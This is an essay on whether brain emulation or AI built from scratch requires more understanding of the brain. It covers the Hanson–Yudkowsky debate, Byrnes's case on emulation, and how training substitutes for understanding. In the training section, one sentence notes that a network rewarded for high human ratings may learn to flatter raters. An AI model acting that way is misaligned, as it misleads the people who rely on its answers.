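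But Yudkowsky didn't think the task was small, so "compressible" would describe his view of intelligence better than "simple". He blamed the failures of AI on researchers who underestimated the brain's algorithms, which do an enormous amount of work that nobody can observe by introspection. He was drawn to the idea that general AI mostly doesn't work until all its parts are in place. In 2011 he said that human intelligence looked like "a bunch of major systems" doing particular tasks together, much as the body has one heart and not a hundred little ones. He and Hanson agreed at the outset that hand-built AI would take a few big insights and lots of little ones.

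The label is also misleading about what he thought builders must know. One of his 2008 posts lists five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence, such as typing in a vast number of common-sense facts. He expected two of them to work given enough time and resources: repeating evolution on an enormous computer and duplicating a human brain part by part. He therefore agreed with Hanson that emulation could succeed without a theory of intelligence, but his own preferred route needed one. He preferred that route partly for safety, since people who don't know how their AI works can't predict what it will do, and partly because he expected insight to make the work easier, as it did when chemistry replaced alchemy.

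De novo AI of this kind needs no component understanding of the brain, but it needs a great deal of functional understanding of minds. It needs less understanding than emulation only if the required insights are few and people can find them. Even then, Hanson's comparison favors de novo AI only if the resulting program is simpler than the best model of a brain cell, not just simpler than a brain.

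### Birds and aircraft

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with flight. Someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will struggle to build a flying machine, but once they understand lift, they can see how a machine might fly without being much like a bird.

The history of aviation mostly supports him. Its pioneers learned from birds, but they didn't need feathers or a model of a bird's muscles. A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley proposed separating the two, with a fixed wing for lift. Otto Lilienthal studied storks, measured the lift of curved wings like theirs, and flew gliders with such wings in the 1890s. Wilbur Wright thought that buzzards recovered their balance by twisting their wingtips, and he and his brother Orville built wings that twisted.

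In its modern form, the rule they were working towards is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2\,S\,C_L$$

where $L$ is the lift, $\rho$ the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the area of the wing, and $C_L$ a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, the lift must equal the aircraft's weight. Nobody could derive $C_L$ from theory at the time. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than published figures had led them to expect, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings. Yudkowsky is "fairly confident" that their final calculations didn't mention birds. That is probably true, but birds had already suggested some of what was worth testing.

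The comparison assumes that intelligence is as easy to define as lift, which an engineer can measure by attaching a wing to a balance. Yudkowsky's nearest equivalent is optimisation power, the ability to hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. For instance, very few arrangements of metal make a working car, yet engineers reliably find one. Optimisation power is a way to score a mind, but the equation for lift also relates the force to things a builder can change, such as speed and wing area. Without that relation, defining intelligence as hitting small targets is closer to defining flight as staying in the air.

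Aircraft also replaced only one thing that birds do, which is fly. No aeroplane finds its own food, heals a damaged wing or raises young. Hanson requires de novo AI to do almost everything useful that a brain does, which is closer to replacing the whole bird. This wouldn't matter if intelligence were a single function like lift, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it is.

A reader of *Failure by Analogy* objected that a precise enough simulation of a bird would fly in a simulated sky, so the comparison doesn't count against emulation. The same reader expected the technology to scan and simulate a human brain to be ready in 15 to 20 years, which gave AI built from scratch, the "airplane" in the analogy, that long to arrive first. Other readers debated why an early flying machine had a beak. Its inventor may have been copying birds blindly, or he may have thought a beak would help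 with stability. Without a theory of flight, he couldn't be sure it would help, and the first builders of an emulation would be in much the same position.

Yudkowsky cautions against expecting two things to behave alike because they look alike, and his caution also applies to comparing intelligence with flight. Engineers could use the principles of flight without copying a bird's wing, but this does little to show that intelligence has principles they could use without copying the brain.

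### The size of the genome

Another argument for a simple design starts from the amount of information in human DNA. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 7.75 \times 10^8 \text{ bytes}$$

The human genome holds 775 megabytes of information, slightly more than a compact disc. This is an upper limit on the size of the brain's inherited design, since the same DNA also covers the liver and the skeleton, and about half of it is repeated sequences. The argument is that if a description this short is enough to grow a brain that can learn physics, engineers don't face an endless task.

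The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, since it has only about one bit for every 27,000 of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses. Genes must instead supply rules by which a growing brain wires itself, and experience and chance determine the rest. By the estimate of two petabytes for its wiring, an adult brain holds more than two million times as much information as the genome.

For the same reason, the 775 megabytes leave out everything a brain learns. A newborn has a complete genome but can't speak or add. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, and Yudkowsky asked whether a baby wasn't a counterexample. Hanson answered that a baby inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct its attention and tell it things. The size of the genome limits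 what a baby inherits in its DNA, but not what it learns from other people. Yudkowsky's picture of AI was similar to Hanson's picture of a baby, except that he expected to build less in at the start.

DNA also does nothing by itself. An egg cell has to read it, and the resulting proteins fold according to the laws of chemistry, which the DNA doesn't have to encode. A programmer who wanted to use the same recipe would have to write both the cell's machinery and the chemistry into the software.

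A short description can still be hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 32 bytes, but there are about $10^{77}$ possible keys, far too many for anyone to try. Researchers have had most of the human genome on disk since the early 2000s and still can't read a design for intelligence from it. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has 100 million base pairs and takes up only 25 megabytes, but no one has been able to get a good model of the worm from it either. When Hanson asked how often powerful insights occur, Yudkowsky himself replied that whether compact insights exist is a different question from whether people are likely to obtain them in reasonable time.

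A worse problem for choosing between the two routes is that the limit also covers brain cells, since the same 775 megabytes hold the instructions for every type of neuron. If that limit implies that the brain has a fairly simple design, it implies the same for its cells. Even if most genes go into keeping cells alive, leaving little information for organising them into a mind, that doesn't make the mind easier to model than the cells, because a modeller on Hanson's route can ignore most of what keeps a cell alive. The choice of route depends on how far people can simplify the cells and the mind, and the genome limits only how complex the originals are.

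### Can anyone describe what a mind does?

The mathematician John von Neumann raised a deeper doubt in a 1948 lecture on automata. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown five years earlier that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. Von Neumann wondered whether such a description is always possible. A triangle is easy to define, but it is harder to say what lets a person see one when its sides are curved or only hinted at, and harder still to describe how people recognise visual likeness in general. He suggested that the simplest complete description of what the visual brain does might be its own pattern of connections.

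If von Neumann were right, an AI builder who wanted human vision could do no better than copy the brain. Trained networks now recognise objects with far fewer connections than the brain's visual system has, so a much smaller system can do at least part of the same job. But nobody has turned one of these networks into a short account of visual likeness, which is what von Neumann doubted was possible.

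Hanson, less extremely, thinks "intelligence" is mostly a name for mental betterness, a vast range of abilities that people happen to value. In the 2011 debate he compared it to what makes New York a good city, which is thousands of little things and no single one in particular. Yudkowsky instead compared intelligence to a car, whose ability to move forward comes from a certain design, though it may look mysterious from outside.

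Hanson had already used the example of a city in a 2010 post, where he imagined brilliant people who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, build one far better than any other, and take over the world with the profits. Nobody worries about this, he wrote, because cities work well by getting lots of details right, and he expects the same of minds. Their parts depend on one another so closely that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once. The genome weakens this comparison somewhat. Unlike a city, a brain has to grow from 775 megabytes of instructions, so any detail in a mind beyond that must come from development and learning, and a machine might be able to learn it too.

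Yudkowsky's evidence that intelligence has a simple design includes the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. He called this evidence weak, and it is. Hanson pointed out that the pattern could arise if people with different talents tend to have children together, or if some general feature of brain chemistry affects every task. The pattern also concerns differences between people, whose brains all have the same major parts. Something that improves performance on every task could vary from person to person even if the brain's design is complex.

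Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that the computer scientist Doug Lenat and his team had been building for decades. Hanson admired it. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that AI was held back more by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of clever architecture, and that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Yudkowsky thought that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He suggested replacing its English words with random symbols to see what the program could still do. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. But he admitted in 2011 that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and guessed that it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

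### What each side should expect to see

Yudkowsky sees intelligence as the ability to learn many things, rather than as knowing them. If he is right, a good general method should carry over to tasks nobody designed it for. Progress should also come in jumps when someone has a new idea, and a small group with the right idea could overtake much larger ones.

Hanson's view implies slower progress, in which each new skill needs its own tools and knowledge and the best systems combine the work of many people. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it a millionfold, but he saw no sign of such a series in AI research. He saw people rearranging a few old concepts, with most successes coming when cheaper hardware let them run old methods with more computing power. His example in 2011 was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*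 by integrating many small contributions. He predicted that even superintelligent machines would get most of their abilities from mental content and computing power, with architecture contributing little.

Today's language models, which use a single general method to learn from an enormous body of human writing, fit neither forecast neatly. They have the breadth that Yudkowsky expected from a good method, but they also need the content that Hanson said no method could do without. A developer could test the two views by cutting the training material and changing the method in separate experiments, each time holding the other fixed. If Yudkowsky is right, changing the method will make the bigger difference, and if Hanson is right, cutting the material will.

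## The case that emulation also requires understanding how the whole brain works

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how simple intelligence is, but both think people could copy a brain without a theory of how it thinks. Byrnes, however, doubts that researchers can get the parts of such a copy right without knowing what the parts are for. He doesn't deny that a copy with all the right parts in the right places would behave like the original.

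*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* compares two procedures for making an emulation. Both begin by collecting a human connectome and as much other data as possible, which Byrnes expects to be the slow and expensive step. In Hanson's procedure, researchers would then measure neurons in the laboratory until they knew how each kind turns inputs into outputs, and run the emulation. In Byrnes's procedure, they would first work out how the human brain works. If they then found that the scan had missed something essential, they would go back and measure it before running an emulation.

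Errors would also be harder to find in one of the two programs he imagines, the long list of neurons. A typical entry might give neuron 782384364 the values A.28 and B.572 and link it to neuron 935783951 through a synapse of type Z.58. If B.572 should have been B.527, nobody could tell by reading the entry. In the readable program, a programmer can check whether a step meant to compute a "prediction error vector" does so.

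Byrnes wishes he were wrong, because he thinks an emulation that nobody understood would be safer. It would behave like a clever, kind person, and anyone who tampered with it would mostly just break it. People who understood the program could give the emulated brain ten times as many cortical neurons, or replace its innate drives with a drive to maximise a share price.

### When the first simulation fails

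Suppose a team has scanned a brain, fitted a model to each kind of cell and started the emulation. The first attempt will almost certainly go wrong. The activity may die out or spread like a seizure, or it may look normal while the emulated person can't form a new memory. The team then has to find out what is wrong with the model or missing from it.

The team already knows of many differences between the model and the brain, because it left out thousands of proteins, most of the chemistry inside the cells, and perhaps all of the glia, the brain's other main class of cell. Further experiments on cells would reveal more differences, but they wouldn't show which one caused the failure, because that depends on what the rest of the circuit does with each cell's output. Byrnes writes that until the simulation reproduces the behaviour, the team has a bad model and doesn't know how to fix it.

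Knowing the circuit's job helps the team narrow its search for the cause of the simulation's failure. If a group of cells keeps time for breathing, a slow chemical process that sets the pace of their firing is a likely cause, and membrane repair is an unlikely one. The team may also find a workaround for something it can't measure. Byrnes adds that researchers who don't know the circuit's job can't judge when to stop, because even when their simulation matches the data, they can't tell whether it matches closely enough.

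Supporters of emulation describe the same difficulty. Byrnes was replying to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan for human emulations before 2040. Its participants include davidad, who wrote the plan, Sandberg, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of them imagines scanning a piece of tissue, simulating it, and getting results that disagree with the experiment. The researcher would look for mistakes in the simulator, then the scan, then the experiment, and finally suspect that the model omits a whole kind of process. AI assistants could speed up the checking, but working out what is missing would still take deep knowledge of the field. The same speaker fears endless fiddling with parameters, since a biological model has so many that even a bad model can fit the data very well.

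Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, is just as cautious in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (2019), where he says nobody can yet put any limit on the biological detail that might matter to how a brain performs tasks. He thinks many common simplifications rest on habit, and he warns against simplifying before understanding. But he is talking about understanding the brain's underlying mechanisms, which includes some understanding of its components, and Hanson never proposed to skip understanding the components.

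The debugging problem gets worse the more often the missing detail is one nobody would have thought to include. Byrnes's examples are mostly evidence about how often that happens.

### Four things a simple cell model would miss

When a mother suckles her young, some neurons in her hypothalamus, a small brain region that controls hormones and basic drives, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng, his group and others spent decades finding out how these neurons synchronize their bursts. They found that the neurons, which aren't linked by synapses or electrical junctions, also release oxytocin inside the brain. This oxytocin doesn't come from synapses, and spikes don't control its release.

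A computer model finally reproduced the bursts in 2008, and Byrnes is fairly sure it was the first to do so. In the model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemical messengers called endocannabinoids from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive a neuron's inputs. The chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. Even a perfect connectome would not include this signal, because it doesn't travel through synapses.

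Byrnes points out that these neurons are unusually easy to study and that the researchers knew what they were trying to reproduce. The behaviour can be described in a sentence, yet building it up from the cells took decades. But Leng's field knew the circuit's job from the start. It lacked component understanding, and had to discover something new about the cells. So the example mainly shows that Hanson's part of the work can be very hard. It also supports Byrnes's larger claim indirectly, since a modeller who didn't know that the cells should burst together might have watched them fire separately and seen no reason to look for a missing signal.

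In his second example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later avoids that food afterwards. Byrnes says this doesn't happen if the sickness comes within minutes or only after several days. He cites 2015 work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum on neurons in the insular cortex, where a new taste sets off two molecular processes. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Presumably a nausea signal has to arrive while they are running for the animal to learn to avoid the food.

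Laboratories that measure how a neuron responds to its inputs usually assume that only the last few seconds matter. If the response also depends on what the animal tasted at breakfast, the measurements will look like noise. Byrnes admits that few people would mind if an emulated scientist lacked taste aversion, but he suspects that ordinary thought relies on similar processes, since an idea seems easier to recall after three hours than after a day. He remembers a paper that proposed a molecular mechanism for this but couldn't find it, so there is little evidence for the claim about ordinary thought.

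Cells can also store information by changing which genes are active in the nucleus. A few researchers, including Sam Gershman, David Glanzman and Randy Gallistel, give this a large role in memory. Byrnes thinks they go much too far and holds the conventional view that people learn mainly through changes at synapses. But he doesn't believe an emulation could ignore gene activity and still behave the same, and he isn't sure whether anyone can measure it across slices of a human brain. If researchers knew what gene activity contributed to a given circuit, they could work out what they would lose by leaving it out. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell whether leaving it out was the reason a simulation failed.

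The last of the four involves receptors, the molecules through which a cell detects chemical signals. Ionotropic receptors are easy to model because they immediately change the flow of charged particles into the neuron at that spot. Metabotropic receptors instead start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. The chain may take almost any length of time, and it may change how the neuron's synapses learn, which genes are active, or how much of some other messenger the cell makes. Byrnes, who notes that he is no expert here, concludes that someone would have to trace these chains by experiment in every kind of neuron that has metabotropic receptors.

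"Almost any effect" describes what the whole family of receptors can do. A particular receptor in a particular kind of cell has a definite effect, which researchers can look up once somebody has measured it. The difficulty of the whole job therefore depends on how many kinds of cell there are.

### Counting kinds of cell and kinds of circuit

Suppose researchers must characterise $N$ different components, such as each type of neuron, to emulate a brain without understanding it. Reverse-engineering the brain would instead require them to understand $M$ different circuits or functional parts. Hanson's case looks strong if $N$ is much smaller than $M$, which would mean that evolution built a great variety of circuits from a few types of component. Byrnes suggests that there are many types of component, and that $N$ may be about equal to $M$.

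His example is an odd junction in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. It joins three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of them works backwards, using a dendrite as its output. He found it by chance and suspects the brain has many more such oddities. He also thinks $M$ can't exceed the hundreds or low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

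The genes limit $N$ in much the same way. Elsewhere Byrnes has cited a survey of RNA, the molecule that cells copy from active genes, which found a few thousand types among four million neurons from around the mouse brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed a much smaller number for humans. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad describes Seung's hypothesis that a few hundred types might be enough, each recognisable by its shape. Davidad thinks this unlikely, because some of what a person has learned probably lies in the density of receptors at each synapse. Byrnes has acknowledged that even a few thousand types would be far easier to characterise than billions of unique cells.

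Equal counts wouldn't mean equal work. If a kind of component takes $a$ years of research on average and a kind of circuit takes $b$, then working from the cells up is the smaller job when

$$N a < M b$$

Since $N$ and $M$ are about equal, the question is whether $a$ is less than $b$. In the oxytocin case, $a$ was decades and $b$ was almost nothing, because anyone can see what the circuit does for the animal. That case is unusually favourable to Byrnes, because it is much harder to say what a patch of cortex does. Nobody has a way to estimate the average of $a$ or $b$.

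The circuit that drives a lobster's stomach, which has about thirty neurons, shows that explaining how a circuit works can be harder than reproducing what it does. The 2008 roadmap listed it among the few modelling successes. Yet according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes without having checked its sources, researchers have had the wiring map for decades and still can't fully explain even small portions of the circuit. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and its composition changes over time. In an earlier post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes uses the circuit to make the more hopeful point that he could write a one-line program to produce the same steady rhythm.

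The variation between animals also suggests that neurons of one type don't share all their settings. If so, builders can't rely on recordings from a sample of cells.

### Koene on testing the model

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, now thinks that builders need to understand more than he once believed. He took part in the 2007 workshop but told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, that the resulting report was not really a roadmap. In his view, it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and left out system identification, which means working out what an unknown device does to its inputs by recording what goes in and out.

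Koene modeled this on Ted Berger's work on an artificial version of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that helps form new memories. Berger described the tissue with an equation that adds up the effects of past spikes, singly and in combination, and fitted the equation to recordings. Koene wanted to divide the whole brain into boxes small enough to model this way. He saw no need for a separate theory of the brain, and asked, "If we can make a good model of something, is that understanding?"

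Jain and Lichtman, in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to help produce a new definition of understanding the brain, grounded in function, and models that predict what neural circuits will do. If a model that predicts well counts as understanding, then any successful emulation would by definition involve understanding the brain. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that builders will have to know what the circuits are for before they can get such a model to work.

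By 2021 Koene had come to agree with him in part. In *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he said that he might once have emphasised that good knowledge of the mechanisms and a good enough scan would give a working brain. He now found this "a bit naïve", because it assumes that researchers have collected the right data, converted them properly into a model's settings, and chosen the right model. All of this needs testing. To test a model of a hippocampus, researchers have to know fairly well how a human hippocampus works before they can ask whether the model matches the hippocampus of a particular man, whom Koene called Steve. He concluded that "we need to understand a heck of a lot about human brains", but not everything about Steve.

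In his 2014 interview, he proposed breaking a piece of tissue into small subsystems and rebuilding its function from models of them. Even then, he warned that the result would be hard to validate if researchers chose the piece arbitrarily, and he suggested using the retina instead. People know what a retina is supposed to do, so they can test a model against that function, but there is no agreed function for a random cube of cortex.

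Koene thinks emulation requires less understanding of the brain than Byrnes does. To test a model hippocampus, a team needs to know how a healthy hippocampus behaves, in enough detail to notice when the model behaves differently. It doesn't have to know why the hippocampus is built as it is.

### Myers on preserving and measuring tissue

The biologist PZ Myers thinks the project fails before anyone has a model to test. In *And everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), he draws on his own work with electron microscopes and zebrafish brains a few hundred microns long. Even in specimens that small, chemical fixatives take hundreds of milliseconds to act, and the cells start to degenerate in the meantime. A faster method slams the tissue against metal cooled with liquid helium, which freezes it in a tenth of a millisecond. But the preservation is excellent only within 5 microns of the surface, and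 by 20 microns ice crystals have disrupted the tissue. A scan of a whole human brain would therefore record cells that had already begun to degenerate.

Myers also thinks a scan would have to capture, among other things, the state of the genes in every nucleus, the positions of rare molecules in every dendritic spine (the tiny bumps where many synapses sit), and the exact concentration of every ion in every compartment. He knew of no fixative that left a cell's chemistry unchanged, and no scanner that could record all of it.

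He was too pessimistic about structure, since researchers later imaged a cubic millimetre of human brain, which is much thicker than 20 microns. He was also probably wrong to require the exact ion concentrations. People wake from general anaesthesia with their memories, so memories can't depend on the brain's precise electrical state at one moment. Koene also thinks a scan probably doesn't need to capture that state. The rare molecules are a harder problem, because if they hold part of what a person has learned, a scan that destroys or ignores them will lose it.

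Myers later allowed that researchers could instead work out the inputs and outputs of a whole region, such as the nucleus accumbens, and model how it gets from one to the other, without knowing what every molecule was doing. His long list of requirements therefore applies to people who copy the brain cell by cell without knowing what they can leave out. In *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), he notes that reading the genome's letters hasn't explained in detail how they produce a cell, and he doesn't expect biologists to get there "by enumerating the bits". This is a good objection to the view that a scan is sufficient, which Hanson doesn't hold.

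### Finding faults without knowing the function

A reader of Byrnes's post replied that "understanding each piece but not the whole is sufficient to emulate a brain". This is right in principle, as the copied 6502 processor showed for one machine. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes's post quotes, Hanson expects people to understand the signalling of individual brain cells in great detail "within a millennium at the most". Hanson and Byrnes could both be right, because Hanson's claim is about what science can eventually do, while Byrnes's is about what people will know by the time an emulation first works.

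Recordings of living tissue are a more practical answer. In the dialogue on davidad's plan, one participant suggests practising on organoids, small lumps of human brain tissue grown from cells in a laboratory. An organoid can be thin enough for a microscope to record all its neurons as they fire. Researchers could then slice and scan the same organoid, build a simulation from the scan, and check whether it reproduced the recorded activity. They could repeat the cycle quickly and cheaply, though in 2023, the participants knew of nobody trying it.

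Recordings like these would give a team some clue about how to fix a bad model. The team could feed each model neuron the signals that the real one received and compare the outputs. The first neurons whose outputs didn't match would show where to look, even if nobody knew what the tissue was for. Byrnes's description of the failed simulation is therefore too pessimistic for tissue that researchers can record completely.

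But the comparison works only for recorded signals. In the oxytocin case, a team that recorded only spikes would see the model neurons fail to burst, but could check every synapse without finding the cause. A ten-minute recording would also miss a process that takes eight hours. And an organoid doesn't do anything, as another participant pointed out, so it has no behaviour to show whether the remaining errors matter. With a worm, one could at least test whether the copy remembered where it had learned to look for food.

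Brain rhythms show why that is a problem. Almost any network of neurons with feedback will oscillate, so a simulation that produces the right rhythm may not have captured anything important about the brain. To find out whether it has, the dialogue's participants would want some measure of behaviour.

They also discuss a way to use physics to decide which details a model can omit, without a theory of what circuits do. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. Molecules diffuse slowly over all but the shortest distances, because the time they take grows with the square of the distance. Crossing a cell body 20 microns wide takes about a million times as long as crossing a 20-nanometre synaptic gap. Fast signalling must therefore be electrical, except across the synapse, and in the brain voltage differences exist only across membranes. A modeller could then ignore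 most of what happens deeper inside the cell.

Even davidad, who makes this argument, thinks people take it too far. He gives a chance of about 70 per cent that measuring the many kinds of membrane protein that control electrical behaviour will delay his plan, and about 30 per cent that glia will. The argument also applies only to quick responses. It would justify leaving slow chemistry out of an emulation that has to answer one question, but taste aversion and gene activity change how a neuron responds hours or days later. An emulated researcher who has to learn a new subject needs whichever of these processes human learning depends on.

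### Why brain-like AI might come first

If Byrnes is right, emulation loses the advantage that Hanson's argument seemed to give it. Suppose nobody can get an emulation to work without understanding the brain's learning algorithms. Anyone who understands them can write them into a program, let it learn from scratch, and have brain-like AI. An emulation would need the same knowledge plus a complete brain scan. Byrnes guesses that even if emulations came first, brain-like AI would follow within a couple of years, because the discoveries behind the emulations would be hard to keep secret.

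Brain-like AI may also require understanding less of the brain. Like Smigrodzki, Byrnes thinks the cortex is fairly uniform. In his earlier post, he describes the neocortex, the part that does most human reasoning, as a machine that learns to predict and to choose actions that bring rewards. He expects anything useful it does to have an explanation that people can follow and program. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where many instincts originate. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, and there may be no simple explanation of what it computes. An AI could work without most of these instincts, but an emulated person probably couldn't.

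This is a problem for Byrnes's own way of making an emulation. If parts of the hypothalamus have no tidy explanation, the emulation's builders will have to copy those parts blindly, which he says doesn't work. But it strengthens his claim about which comes first, because AI builders could leave out the parts that are hardest to explain. He calls his belief that people will understand the neocortex well enough for AI within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and acknowledges that many neuroscientists think understanding the human brain will take centuries.

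The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is the inference that knowing enough to repair an emulation means knowing enough to design a mind. Leng's field learned how a few thousand cells time the release of milk, which doesn't help anyone build an AI that can do science. A team might learn what each of hundreds of circuits should do, and correct the model when a circuit behaved differently, without learning how the circuits produce intelligence together. It could leave that unexplained because the scan would supply their arrangement. The roadmap predicts that builders would end up with roughly this sort of broad, low-level knowledge. Byrnes's conclusion follows only if the repairs extend to the cortex and require knowing why its learning rules work, and his four main examples don't establish that. Two concern reactions to food and suckling, and the other two concern what cells can do in general.

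AI builders might not need to wait for the complete account, however. Some critics of emulation research argue that a project to copy the whole brain must first produce working models of parts of it, since some parts are much easier to record and model than others. AI builders could then use the model of any part that contributes to human intelligence, long before the remaining parts were ready for an emulation. Schons, who supports emulation, sees a similar benefit in using emulations to study the computational solutions that nature has found, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

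This is a forecast about research that has barely started, since AI developers have so far taken little from detailed simulations of brain tissue. The risk also differs between kinds of research. Byrnes expects a wiring map of the cortex to reveal little about how the cortex learns, because it would mostly record the results of one brain's learning. He therefore favours mapping human brains as soon as possible, and would like neuroscientists to wait until much later to study the cortex's learning algorithms.

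## The case that training can replace understanding on both routes

Hanson assumes that people must understand either a brain or a brain cell well enough to build a working substitute for it. Modern AI suggests that engineers can instead set up an automatic search for a substitute. They have to understand the search, but they can use the substitute without knowing how it works.

Natural selection is the oldest example, since it produced human brains without anyone having to understand how they work. Training a neural network is a much faster search because it doesn't depend on helpful mutations arising by chance.

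### How training finds a program

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, engineers take four steps:

1. They choose an architecture, which is the general form of the formula. It fixes how many weights there are and how they combine with the input, but the weights themselves usually start as random numbers.
2. They choose an objective, a score for how wrong an output is. A language model gets a bad score if it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next in a text.
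3. They collect data, such as a large part of the text on the internet.
4. They run gradient descent. A computer calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L(\theta)$ for the error on the data and $\eta$ for the size of the step, each round makes the change

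$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how steeply the error rises with each weight.

No one ever has to say what makes a sentence grammatical or a chess position strong. The engineers do need to know which architectures learn well, whether the objective rewards what they want, whether the data covers the job, and how to test the result. These are easy to get wrong. For example, if people rate a network's answers and the objective is a high rating, the network may learn to flatter them. Engineers learn much of this by trial and error, and it is mostly knowledge about the search.

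Training also changes the comparison between the two routes. Hanson thought de novo AI could be easier only if the best substitute for a brain were simpler than the best model of a brain cell. That follows if people have to work out the whole substitute themselves. But if a search such as training supplies most of it, the substitute can be very complex and still easy to get, as long as people can find a good enough search method.

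### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical case for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward. Sutton describes a pattern that recurs through 70 years of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, and it improves for a while. Then the improvement levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes it.

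The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years putting human understanding of chess into their programs. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where the program also learned from games it played against itself. In the 1970s the American defence agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

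Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only search and learning, the methods that can find this complexity. So he agrees with Hanson about how much a mind contains, and with Yudkowsky that a general method can acquire it. But he doesn't ask for the deep theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky wanted.

His examples are all successes for his view, and two of them, chess and Go, are unusually favourable to it. Both games have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can practise against itself as much as its owners can afford. Nobody can score a scientific career or a friendship that way. His argument also depends on computing getting steadily cheaper.

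The knowledge that training replaced was mostly about the subject matter or how researchers thought their own minds worked, and very little of it was neuroscience. Sutton also mentions that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, including convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Some of these ideas came from studying brains.

### What AI took from neuroscience

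Most of the early history below comes from Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. The rows on reward and on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, add two ideas that are just as important.

| Idea | Origin | What it took from the study of brains |
|---|---|---|
| **Units that switch on or off** | McCulloch and Pitts, 1943 | The observation that a neuron either fires or doesn't |
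| **Learning by changing connections** | Hebb, 1949; Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1958 | The idea that use strengthens a pathway |
| **Layers that detect larger and larger patterns** | Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats | A simplified plan of the visual system |
| **Learning from reward** | Psychologists' experiments on animals, which computer scientists later turned into algorithms | Mostly facts about behaviour |
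| **Backpropagation** | Paul Werbos; Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, 1986 | Nothing directly |
| **The transformer** | Engineers at Google, 2017, working on translation | Nothing directly |

Backpropagation calculates $\nabla L(\theta)$ efficiently when a network has many layers. Without it, engineers couldn't tell which of a deep network's weights contributed to a mistake. In the 2010s, again without using knowledge of the brain, engineers learned to run many of the calculations at the same time, and networks grew from a few layers to hundreds.

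AI did borrow the ideas in the top half of the table from neuroscience, but a student could learn all the neuroscience in them in an afternoon. Some of it was also wrong. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts account of nervous systems is "complete rubbish", yet networks descended from it work. An emulation, however, needs accurate models of cells, and a real neuron does so much more than an artificial unit that imitating one takes a network of several layers.

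A reward-learning algorithm later helped neuroscientists explain the behavior of certain brain cells. In the 1990s, they noticed that certain neurons that release dopamine fire much like the error signal in the algorithm, which researchers had written without needing to know about those neurons.

Engineers might not have tried layers of simple units if they had never seen a brain. In that case, AI owes more to neuroscience than the short list of borrowed ideas suggests. Some researchers also expect to borrow more. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group reported in preliminary work in 2024 that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, which gives engineers a reason to copy its methods. So far, this is evidence that neuroscience could improve AI, but not that AI needs it.

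### Short code and enormous weights

Trained networks now do far more kinds of tasks than the systems Hanson had in mind when he wrote *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*. A single language model can write essays, solve mathematical problems and find bugs in programs. These abilities came from the kind of search described above, without a working model of any brain.

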